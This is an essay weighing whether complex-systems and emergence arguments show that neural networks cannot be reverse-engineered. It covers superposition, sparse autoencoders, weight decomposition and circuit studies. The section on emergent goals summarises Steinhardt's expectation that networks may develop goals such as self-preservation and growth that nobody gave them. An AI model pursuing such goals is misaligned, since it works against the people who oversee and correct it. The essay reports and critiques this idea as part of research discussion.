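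Strong emergence would support the critics' whole case, including the claim that complete understanding is impossible, but it is hard to see how a network's behaviour could qualify. In a 1925 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad required that an emergent property not be deducible from even the most complete knowledge of the parts, studied in isolation or in other wholes. Someone who knows how each neuron and attention head treats its inputs, and how they are all connected, can deduce a network's output for any text, as a computer does every time it runs the model. This deduction takes billions of multiplications and does not explain why the network produced that output. The absence of strong emergence therefore defeats the claim that complete understanding is impossible in principle, at least for behaviour, but it does not refute the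 milder versions of the argument.

Weak emergence is everywhere in neural networks, since the rule for adjusting weights reveals little about what a network will learn. But it depends partly on what people expect, so it can diminish as they learn more. Nobody programmed the two heads in the Petra Novak example to work together, yet their circuit can be separated into two heads with different jobs. Some philosophers use the term to mean more than surprise. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) treats weak emergence as a real feature of the world that is compatible with everything being physical, and she thinks some complex systems plausibly have it. But this view doesn't establish whether a particular system has separable parts.

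### "More Is Different"

Writers usually cite the physicist Philip Anderson for the idea that large systems have properties of their own, and Wei and colleagues trace their definition of emergence to him. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted reductionism, the view that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, and thought that nearly all working scientists, himself included, did so without question. But he rejected the converse, which he called constructionism, the idea that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe.

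His main example was broken symmetry. In a later column, published by the American Institute of Physics (1991), he described it as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that of the forces governing it. In a simplified magnet, for example, the forces between atoms favour no direction over any other, but when the material cools enough, the atoms all line up in one direction. The forces alone don't determine which direction, and a physicist who had only studied two or three atoms would probably not have guessed that the atoms in a magnet line up at all.

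Anderson's essay is a fair warning about the difficulty of working upwards from the laws, such as predicting what a huge model will be able to do from the training rule and the mathematics of a neuron. Interpretability researchers mostly work in the other direction. They start with a finished network whose behavior they have observed and look for the causes inside it, an approach Anderson did not object to.

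"More Is Different" does support part of the critics' case. It says that "Psychology is not applied biology" and argues that each level of complexity needs its own research and concepts. If this is right, explaining a language model in terms of single neurons may be as unhelpful as explaining a quarrel in terms of molecules. Many interpretability researchers would agree.

### A shorter description that still predicts

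Krakauer and colleagues think that machine learning researchers have mostly misused the word "emergence". In complexity science, they write, emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones, and a shorter description that uses those summary variables and still predicts the system. The summary variables must "screen off" the details, meaning that once the summary is known, the details add nothing important to the prediction. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because the strength and stiffness of steel screen off what its electrons are doing. This definition does not require a sudden change.

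They list five conditions and apply the term when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling. Adding more components of a generic kind produces a new organisation, which has a new and simpler description.
2. Criticality. The system changes rapidly or discontinuously at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation again calls for a new description.
3. Compression. The system itself forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
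4. Novel bases. The system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, much as a screen makes all its colours from red, green and blue.
5. Generalisation. What the system acquires in one task helps it to solve different ones.

Conditions 3 and 4 are close to what interpretability researchers hope to find. If a network represented its inputs with a small alphabet of features, researchers would have features to interpret, and Krakauer and colleagues call bases "compositional and interpretable". On this definition, showing that a network is emergent would be a large step towards understanding it, so a critic who cites emergence as a reason for pessimism needs another definition.

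Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways emergence comes about. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex structure by following simple rules, without being individually adjusted. The molecules of a fluid produce waves and whirlpools this way. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from a complicated environment. Brains, economies and language models extract facts and rules from that environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually to fit it, as training adjusts every weight in a language model.

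A knowledge-in system can still have global properties that let us predict its behavior without knowing the details. Krakauer and colleagues give flocking birds as an example, along with a type of neural network that recovers a complete memory from a fragment. But they require stronger evidence for such properties in knowledge-in systems, because a trained system might perform well without any simplification inside it. At the extreme, it could match the details of its environment one by one, without having or needing a coarse-grained internal model.

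They find the evidence for language models provocative but incomplete. A skill that seems to appear unexpectedly may have been in the training text. They contrast a gifted mathematician, who applies a few ideas to many problems, with "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and suspect that today's models are closer to the calculators. This is an opinion about models in general, and the paper contains no new experiments to support it.

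### A gas, an ant colony and a language model

The step from "emergent" to "not decomposable" can be tried on three systems, starting with the easiest.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each one takes six numbers. But an engineer can calculate the pressure from just the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure, wherever the individual molecules are. The description can be this short because the molecules are nearly interchangeable and so numerous that their individual differences average out. Emergence here makes an otherwise hopeless problem easy. The gas isn't hard to study in parts either, since half a litre behaves much like the whole.

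The critics could reasonably reply that nobody discovered the gas laws by reverse-engineering molecules. A short, high-level description may let people skip the parts, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend for neural networks. But anyone can measure the temperature of a gas from outside. For knowledge-in systems, Krakauer and colleagues argue that external behaviour is not enough to establish emergence, and that researchers have to find out what is happening "under the hood". If a language model has summary variables, people will probably have to look inside it to find them.

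An ant colony is an intermediate case. Krakauer and colleagues list the chemical trails of insects as knowledge-in emergence, since evolution shaped how each insect responds to them. Suppose one route to food takes an ant one minute each way, and another takes two. Ants on the short route make twice as many trips an hour, so they leave twice as much scent. Later ants prefer the stronger scent, and eventually most of the colony uses the short route. To predict this, a biologist needs to know how much scent is on each route and how many ants are out, but not which route each ant took.

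An ant colony can choose between two routes even though no single ant compares them. A biologist can explain the choice completely from what each ant does and how scent builds up. The colony's behaviour is emergent, but it follows from the parts and their arrangement, which makes the colony a composed system in Wimsatt's sense. An explanation this simple depends on the ants being alike. If a few old ants remembered particular feeding sites, their memories would not average out, and the biologist would have to study those ants individually.

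A language model has learned many particular facts. Swapping two molecules in a gas has no measurable effect, but randomly swapping weights throughout a language model would soon ruin it. A summary such as "good at geography" might predict the model's exam mark, but not its answer for the capital of Mongolia, which depends on something it learned about Mongolia in particular. Whether a short description is good enough therefore depends on what someone wants to predict. This is the best support that emergence gives the critics, and it fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases.

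Knowledge-in emergence supports only part of the complex-systems argument. It is a reason to expect long explanations, which concerns step 3. Step 2 needs evidence that the details are entangled, and the way they got into the network doesn't provide it. Details that don't average away may still be separate from one another. If a model stored capital cities like entries in a telephone directory, a complete account would be long, but each entry could be understood on its own.

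Researchers found that OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues count this as a possible case of emergence through compression, because the state of the board summarises everything in the earlier moves that affects which moves are legal next. But they note that another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first appeared. They also see only weak evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

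In cases like this, Berti and colleagues propose asking whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the weights still help predict the behaviour once the circuit is known. Researchers have not yet asked these questions about most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

### Emergent goals

Steinhardt's 2023 blog post *Complex systems are hard to control* describes a more worrying kind of emergence. He argues that complex adaptive systems often pursue goals that nobody gave them and none of their members has. Ant colonies find food and defend their nests, although each ant only follows simple rules. During parts of the Covid pandemic, society seemed to have the "goal" of keeping the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infected, close to 1. When cases fell, people became less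 careful, and cases rose again. Steinhardt thinks self-preservation and growth are common emergent goals.

He grants that neurons, unlike the members of a firm, are not agents, but suggests that groups of neurons spread across a network could come to act like an agent. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion seems to defend itself by supplying the patient with reasons to give in. He wrote at the time that emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, but that he expected them to arise.

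Steinhardt defines emergence cautiously, as behaviour at one scale that cannot be *easily* reduced to behaviour at smaller scales. He then draws the stronger conclusion that failures "cannot be traced to individual components". This is true if it means that no single person kept an epidemic's reproduction number near 1. But Steinhardt himself explains the number in one sentence, by describing how people respond to news about cases. Similarly, if a goal were spread over thousands of neurons, a search for the one neuron responsible would fail, but there might still be a short explanation of how those neurons produce the goal together.

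The most detailed objection in the comments is that the thesis is partly circular. If people call a system complex because they find it hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. This is a little unfair to Steinhardt, who defines a complex adaptive system by its many interacting parts, which adapt to their environment and to one another. The objection applies better to careless uses of "emergent". If a critic of reverse-engineering defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that cannot be explained from the parts, then emergent behaviour is "not decomposable" by definition, and the critic still has to show that neural networks are emergent in that sense. The same commenter also objects that Steinhardt's examples mostly involve a single attempt at control, when people usually learn from each failure and try again.

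Another commenter took the post's pessimism about modularity as a challenge for interpretability. If researchers could identify modules in a transformer and work out their purpose, they might be able to test each module separately, as engineers do. The commenter added that interpretability research would have to be far more advanced than it was.

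## Concepts spread across many neurons

Single neurons are poor candidates for a network's modules, because networks usually spread a concept over many of them. In their article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that this may be why sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the method that Google DeepMind made a lower priority in 2025, have been hard to get working. Some concepts, they write, may be "distributed too widely across the network". They also raise the possibility that a model's operations don't rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts. The two claims are different, because a concept could be spread over ten thousand neurons and still be a separate part of the network, much as radio stations are separate although their signals reach the aerial together.

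### Distributed codes

The idea of a distributed code, in which a network represents a concept across several units, is about three decades older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues' history of the field goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed such codes and Hinton showed that networks can learn them.

A network could store eight people using eight neurons, one for each person, or using three neurons that are each on or off, one each for nationality, generation and sex. In the second code, no neuron stands for a particular person, and destroying one neuron damages the record of everybody. But the code is easy to interpret because each neuron has its own meaning. Hinton's network was a favourable case of this kind, since its neurons, according to Barez and colleagues, encoded interpretable features of the concepts it had learned.

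Many neurons in modern networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. They can also look much simpler than they are, like the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset. Suppose, for example, that song titles raise a neuron's activation by 4 and chemical names raise it by 3. In a collection of magazine articles, the twenty sentences that activate it most might all contain song titles, while in a collection of laboratory reports they would contain chemical names. A researcher who had seen only one collection would miss the other pattern and mislabel the neuron.

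Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that researchers often announce the role of a neuron or circuit, only for others to find exceptions. The complaint is fair for neurons, but a network may be understandable even when its individual neurons are confusing. A neuron is one axis of a coordinate system, and a different set of axes may separate what the neurons mix, as it did for "plural" and "past tense" in the earlier example. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is unnecessarily long and made of parts that each have several roles.

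### More features than dimensions

A change of axes can separate no more features than there are neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features directions that overlap slightly.

This is possible because a space with many dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The overlap between two directions is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions of length one each have 1,000 coordinates with a typical size of 1/√1,000. Their cosine is the sum of the 1,000 products of matching coordinates, each about 1/1,000 in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Such sums grow only with the square root of the number of terms, so the typical cosine is √1,000/1,000,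 or about 0.03. At most 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but among a million random directions, even the closest pair would probably have a cosine of only about 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees.

The small overlaps still cause errors. A later layer can read a feature's strength by measuring how far the activations extend in that feature's direction, but every other active feature shifts the measurement slightly. With 20 other features active at strength 1, the typical error is √20 × 0.03, or about 0.14, which a network can tolerate. With 1,000 active, the error is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

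Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small network can learn to do this. Braun and colleagues, who reused the model, write it as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. W compresses the list into fewer numbers, Wᵀ expands it again, b shifts each result by a fixed amount, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The network is trained to reproduce its input. When the inputs are sparse enough, training often arranges the features' directions in a regular polygon.

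With five features and two hidden numbers, the polygon is a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A shift of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the correct feature is left. Its value is now 0.69, but the network can make up the difference by lengthening its directions. If the first and third features are both present, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the shift and ReLU reduce to zero. The second feature, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and stays positive after the shift, although it is absent from the input.

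Superposition supports both sides of the argument. It explains why neurons respond to unrelated things while keeping the idea that the network has separate features. But the separation is imperfect, and it is worst when an input contains many features at once, which is a defensible form of the critics' point about many weak connections and unusual cases. Superposition also makes the features harder to find. Standard methods of factoring a matrix produce at most as many components as the matrix has dimensions, so, as Braun and colleagues point out, these methods could not recover five features from two hidden numbers even in principle.

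### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to recover features that are in superposition. It has two parts. An encoder converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, with one number for each item in a learned dictionary and nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary directions d in those amounts, plus a constant offset c:

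x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which for values of z that are never negative comes to

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) ]

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. With this term alone, the SAE could use any dense mixture of dictionary items, meaningful or not. The second term penalises all activity in the dictionary, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, and would switch every item off if it were the only term. Together they favour an accurate reconstruction from a few items.

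The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For example, if a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 0.4, the value of z that minimises (3 − z)² + 0.4z is 2.8. Several newer designs avoid the penalty by limiting the number of active items directly. One of them, TopK, keeps the k largest values of z and sets the rest to zero.

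Training produces a dictionary that describes the network's activations compactly, but neither term of the loss measures how the network uses them. Researchers then have to find out whether the network uses the dictionary's items.

### Do the dictionaries contain the network's parts?

SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 dictionary items for 2,304 activation values. A good SAE, using about 160 items at a time, accounted for 85% of the variation. Researchers sometimes call the remainder "dark matter". It could consist of noise, features too rare to be in the dictionary, or something that isn't made of features, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

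The remainder matters to the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million items. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as it had 10% of the way through training. Most of the improvement comes early in training, so the drop is smaller than it may sound. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a drop to the level reached after 9.4% of training corresponded to a prediction error of 2.99 instead of 2.71. But the GPT-4 result concerns only one layer, and errors from several layers can accumulate.

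Another difficulty is that a dictionary's items depend on its size. Bushnaq and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 items for transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. In the smaller dictionary, 57% of the items had several close matches in the larger one. This feature splitting can be useful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a muddled "bank" feature that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". But a dictionary with enough items could also have a separate item for every example in the training text, which would explain nothing.

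Absorption is a more damaging fault. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short" because a separate "short" item has absorbed part of its direction. This lowers the loss. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two directions of length one, at right angles, for "starts with S" and for everything else about the word. Two items with activity 1 each would add 2λ to the loss. A single item pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with an activity of 1.41 and adds only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors merging the two in the SAE even if the network uses them separately. Someone who relied on the "starts with S" feature as a detector would miss words without knowing it.

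The dictionary also changes with the random seed. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data from a different starting point often preserves fewer than half of its features. Frequent and semantically clear features tend to return, while rare ones vary a lot. Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning a single set of basic parts that any proper decomposition of the network would find. Some researchers have responded by changing the network. Barez and colleagues mention work from 2026 that trains a language model together with its SAE and pushes the dictionary directions towards right angles with each other. This makes the features recoverable, but they are features of a model altered to have them.

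### Failing on a problem with a known answer

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so none of this shows whether an SAE would find a network's parts if they existed. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated synthetic activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each sample as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

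When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features; one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly always the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

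The experiment is just as much a problem for the critics. These activations were built as sums of separate features, and most of the SAEs still failed to find them. An SAE may fail on a language model because the training method is bad at finding separate features, so its failure doesn't show that the model has none.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the encoder's weights or the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values throughout training. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

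The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the ordinary ones, explaining 79% of the variation compared with 85%. In a test of interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each item and then used it to predict which passages would activate the item. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen items and 90% for ordinary ones. Soft-frozen SAEs also did as well or better on a test of causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

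Calling these directions random overstates how limited they were, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. By chance, that cosine would be only about 0.02 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so these directions could learn a great deal. The strictly frozen versions are a better test, and their results were mixed. With fixed random directions, the explained variation fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to about 0.6. But on a test of whether a single item could identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, a strictly frozen SAE and an ordinary one both scored 70%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of items, some will match a given concept by luck.

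In a related 2025 result, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can produce interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. These features presumably reflect regularities in the text. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. But much of the case for SAEs rested on these evaluations, so the two criticisms are hard to separate.

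The disappointing results that led Google DeepMind to change its priorities, such as the test on harmful intent, were about how useful SAEs are. The usual simple baseline for such a task is a linear probe. Researchers label examples as harmful or harmless and look for the single direction in activation space that best separates them. If the probe works, the network has a direction that tracks the concept, even if the SAE's dictionary has no good match for it. If an SAE failed to beat a working probe, that would be evidence against the SAE but slight evidence for the idea that concepts correspond to directions.

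### Dividing the weights instead

An SAE describes activations, which are the results of a network's calculations. In early 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed dividing the weights, which perform the calculations. If one writes all of a network's weights as a single long list θ, the aim of their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), is to express it as a sum of lists of the same length:

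θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A component may involve neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues imagine one that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the network's output on texts about the sky but not on other texts.

Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements. They must add up to the original weights. On any given input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each must also be simple, which roughly means that it reads from and writes to few directions. The first requirement is the main difference from SAEs, because it ties the components to the network's actual weights.

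Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In the toy model of superposition, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD found a component matching each feature's column of weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Another network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so most neurons had to take part in several. APD still found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues gave this network an input and removed half of the components at random, keeping the relevant one, the output usually barely changed. Some components partly carried a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers. These networks are tiny, but they disprove the general premise that distributed representation prevents decomposition.

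APD did not extend easily to real models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called it impractical because it required too much computation and was sensitive to training settings, and they offered a more scalable replacement. Bushnaq and colleagues used a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, April 2026), to take apart a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, except for the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

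VPD has a stricter test for which components an input needs. Suppose component A raises a word's score by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the network used neither. VPD requires that the components judged unneeded can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination without changing the output, so removing only A would expose the mistake. The rule also excludes a dictionary with a separate made-up component for every training example, because leaving in some of the components meant for other examples would spoil the output. Nobody can test every combination, so during training the method tries random ones and searches for those that damage the output most.

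The result was about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position in a text, or about 2%. How well the model predicted text depended on what happened to the others:

| Pieces used at each position | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with some measured importance | 2.94 |

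Many pieces were easy to label, such as one that responds to "and", "or" and "but". Feature splitting nearly disappeared. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method room for eight times as many pieces, it used about as many as before.

The pieces also explained behaviour spread over several attention heads. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied had a previous-token head, like the one in the Petra Novak example, but several other heads did the same job to some extent. VPD traced the behaviour in one layer to two pieces that spanned all of that layer's heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed the attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to those words. Someone studying the heads separately would have found several heads doing overlapping versions of the same job.

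Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with an "o", as in ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They admit that they chose an easy case.

The most serious weakness appears when someone deliberately looks for harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues searched among supposedly unnecessary pieces of the model for the removals that would change its predictions most. They measured the change by the divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. So removing thousands of pieces that hardly matter individually can severely disrupt the output. This is the closest this research comes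 to demonstrating the critics' "countless weak nonlinear connections".

How much this matters depends on whether such combinations ever occur outside a deliberate search. Random changes to the same pieces did little harm, as the third row of the table shows. Bushnaq and colleagues think the remaining interactions matter only in extremely rare cases, and that leaving them out is usually worth it because the description becomes much shorter. They also say that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, though they don't know how much is enough. Their position is reasonable for someone who wants to understand ordinary behaviour, but less so for someone worried about rare and dangerous behaviour.

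VPD also does not reliably find the same parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with a different seed, the directions that pieces read from and wrote to had an average cosine of about 0.5 with those of their closest counterparts. Untrained pieces scored 0.13, and transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues now think it quite possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions. They have traced which pieces influence which, but say they have not yet explained what each piece computes from the others' outputs. A forum post announcing the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". In the report itself, they are more cautious and expect further problems to appear in larger models.

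### The track-record argument

These results make it easier to judge Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments. Its five items test different claims, and some have little to do with reverse-engineering networks.

The failure of saliency maps isn't evidence for or against decomposition, because they don't divide a network into parts and would work no better or worse on a network with perfectly separate modules. Their failure does show that a convincing picture can easily mislead, which applies to SAEs as well.

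Feature visualisation and the BERT study are more relevant, because both concern single neurons. They count only against the decomposition that treats each neuron as a part. Superposition can explain why single neurons are so confusing, and people who accept it would expect this even in a network with clean features. The Chinchilla study concerns a circuit, which raises different difficulties, including components that can substitute for one another.

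The evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a direct attempt to find a network's features, does support the critics. The dictionaries of features that SAEs learn omit part of the activations, change with the random seed and the dictionary size, and score well on tests that partly random SAEs can also pass. But these failures don't show that a network lacks separable parts, since most SAEs also failed on data made entirely of separate parts.

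This reply could become impossible to disprove, because each time a method fails, its defenders can say that the parts exist and the next method will find them. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that repeated excitement and disappointment should make people more sceptical of the next announcement. How much more depends on whether researchers learned from each failure, and to some extent they did. The failure of single neurons as units of explanation led to SAEs, and the splitting and absorption in SAEs were among the reasons for dividing the weights. VPD was also put to tests it could have failed, such as whether the number of pieces stays steady when there is room for more, and it did fail one, the search for harmful combinations.

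Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". That was already too strong as a description of the science in May 2025, when researchers had separated functions that share neurons in toy networks. It was harder to dispute as a description of what the work had done for the large models that people use. Despite progress since then, a large gap remains. Chinchilla, which DeepMind researchers studied in 2023, has about a thousand times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart.

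## Circuits, redundancy and self-repair

The Chinchilla study looked for a circuit, and researchers have found circuits in many other language models, mostly by ablation. How much of a behaviour a circuit seems to explain therefore depends on what ablation can detect, and ablating components one at a time can miss a lot.

### Removing one part at a time

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, and both signals equal 1. If a researcher sets either signal alone to 0, the output is still 1, but if both are set to 0, the output falls to 0. Someone who tested the signals separately and added up the effects would conclude that they contribute nothing, although they alone determine the output.

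| Output | With both signals | Without one | Without both | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Their sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the effects of removing components one at a time gives the right answer only when the output is a sum of the components' separate contributions. Removing components in combination would address this, but ten components have 1,023 possible combinations and 26 have about 67 million, so researchers can usually test only a selection.

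Hendrycks and Woodside listed redundancy as a hallmark of complex systems. Redundancy makes parts harder to find, but not inseparable. A twin-engine aeroplane may keep flying when one engine is shut down, but an engineer can still explain each engine by itself.

Compensation is a harder case, because a later component does something different when an earlier one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe it with a toy model:

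y = x + f(x, u)

Let y = x + f, where x is the output of the main component, normally equal to the input u, and f is the output of a later component. Suppose f is 0 when x equals u, and is u otherwise. Then y equals u even if someone sets x to 0, which is self-repair. If f is instead always −x, the later component cancels the main component's output, so y is always 0. Ablating x doesn't change y in this case either.

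Researchers detect compensation by comparing an ablation's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component is held at its original value. The total effect also includes the reactions of later components. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, later components have compensated.

### A circuit for choosing a name

One of the most thoroughly studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million weights and 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

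Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the original run, but only along the path leading straight to the final scores. A few late heads had a large effect. They then searched for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. The main steps they found were these:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared and record where.
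2. Another group of heads carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads give most of their attention to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It includes a previous-token head and induction heads like those in the Petra Novak example, but here the induction heads mainly help signal that a name has appeared before. Some heads lower the score of the correct name, which may make confident mistakes less likely.

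Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of every attention head outside the circuit with averages but left all the MLPs running. The gap between the names was still 87% of its original size, which is above the range that Barez and colleagues consider typical. The model could do without almost any single MLP, but it failed completely when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% is therefore the result for the circuit's 26 heads together with a set of MLPs that nobody had explained.

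Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once. These heads had seemed to produce the answer, but to the researchers' surprise, the gap between the logits for the correct and incorrect names shrank by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the correct name instead. The researchers called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while others had done something different, such as copying the subject of the sentence.

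Sufficiency scores don't reveal omissions like this. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model's score, although those heads matter when others fail. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and checking whether both got worse by the same amount. The difference was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched deliberately for damaging sets, they found one for which the scores differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The heads in such sets usually had no obvious connection with one another.

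Bushnaq and colleagues found the same contrast between random and deliberate removals when they decomposed a model's weights. The results from two quite different methods, applied to two different models, therefore suggest that an account can be good enough for ordinary purposes and still omit interactions that matter in special combinations.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 small uses repetition to rule out a name, an extra sentence mentioning "Mary", the correct name, should cause more errors. Such sentences raised the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

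### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

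Self-repair occurred anyway. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, removing a layer that had been adding 3 points to the score would lower it by only about 0.9 points.

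Some of this compensation came from certain late MLPs rather than from a backup. These MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word, and they lowered it less when the ablated layer no longer raised it. McGrath and colleagues warn that ablation can therefore underestimate a component's importance, and that important components may be the most robust to it. They add that the compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still provides some information.

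Another of their findings is more encouraging for reverse engineering. Apart from the layer that compensated, the later attention layers in their examples hardly changed what they contributed to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call the layers "relatively loosely coupled", which is close to what Simon required of a nearly decomposable system. But they measured only direct contributions to the final score, so they could have missed changes in the information that layers pass to one another.

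Transformers are a type of residual network, and residual networks had already proved tolerant of missing layers. McGrath and colleagues describe 2016 experiments in which Veit and others removed layers from image classifiers and found that many layers did not depend on one another. Lad and others reported in 2024 that language models can also tolerate having layers swapped. Information in the residual stream can bypass any one layer, which helps explain this tolerance. But the tolerance alone doesn't show whether the layers do separate jobs or several do the same one.

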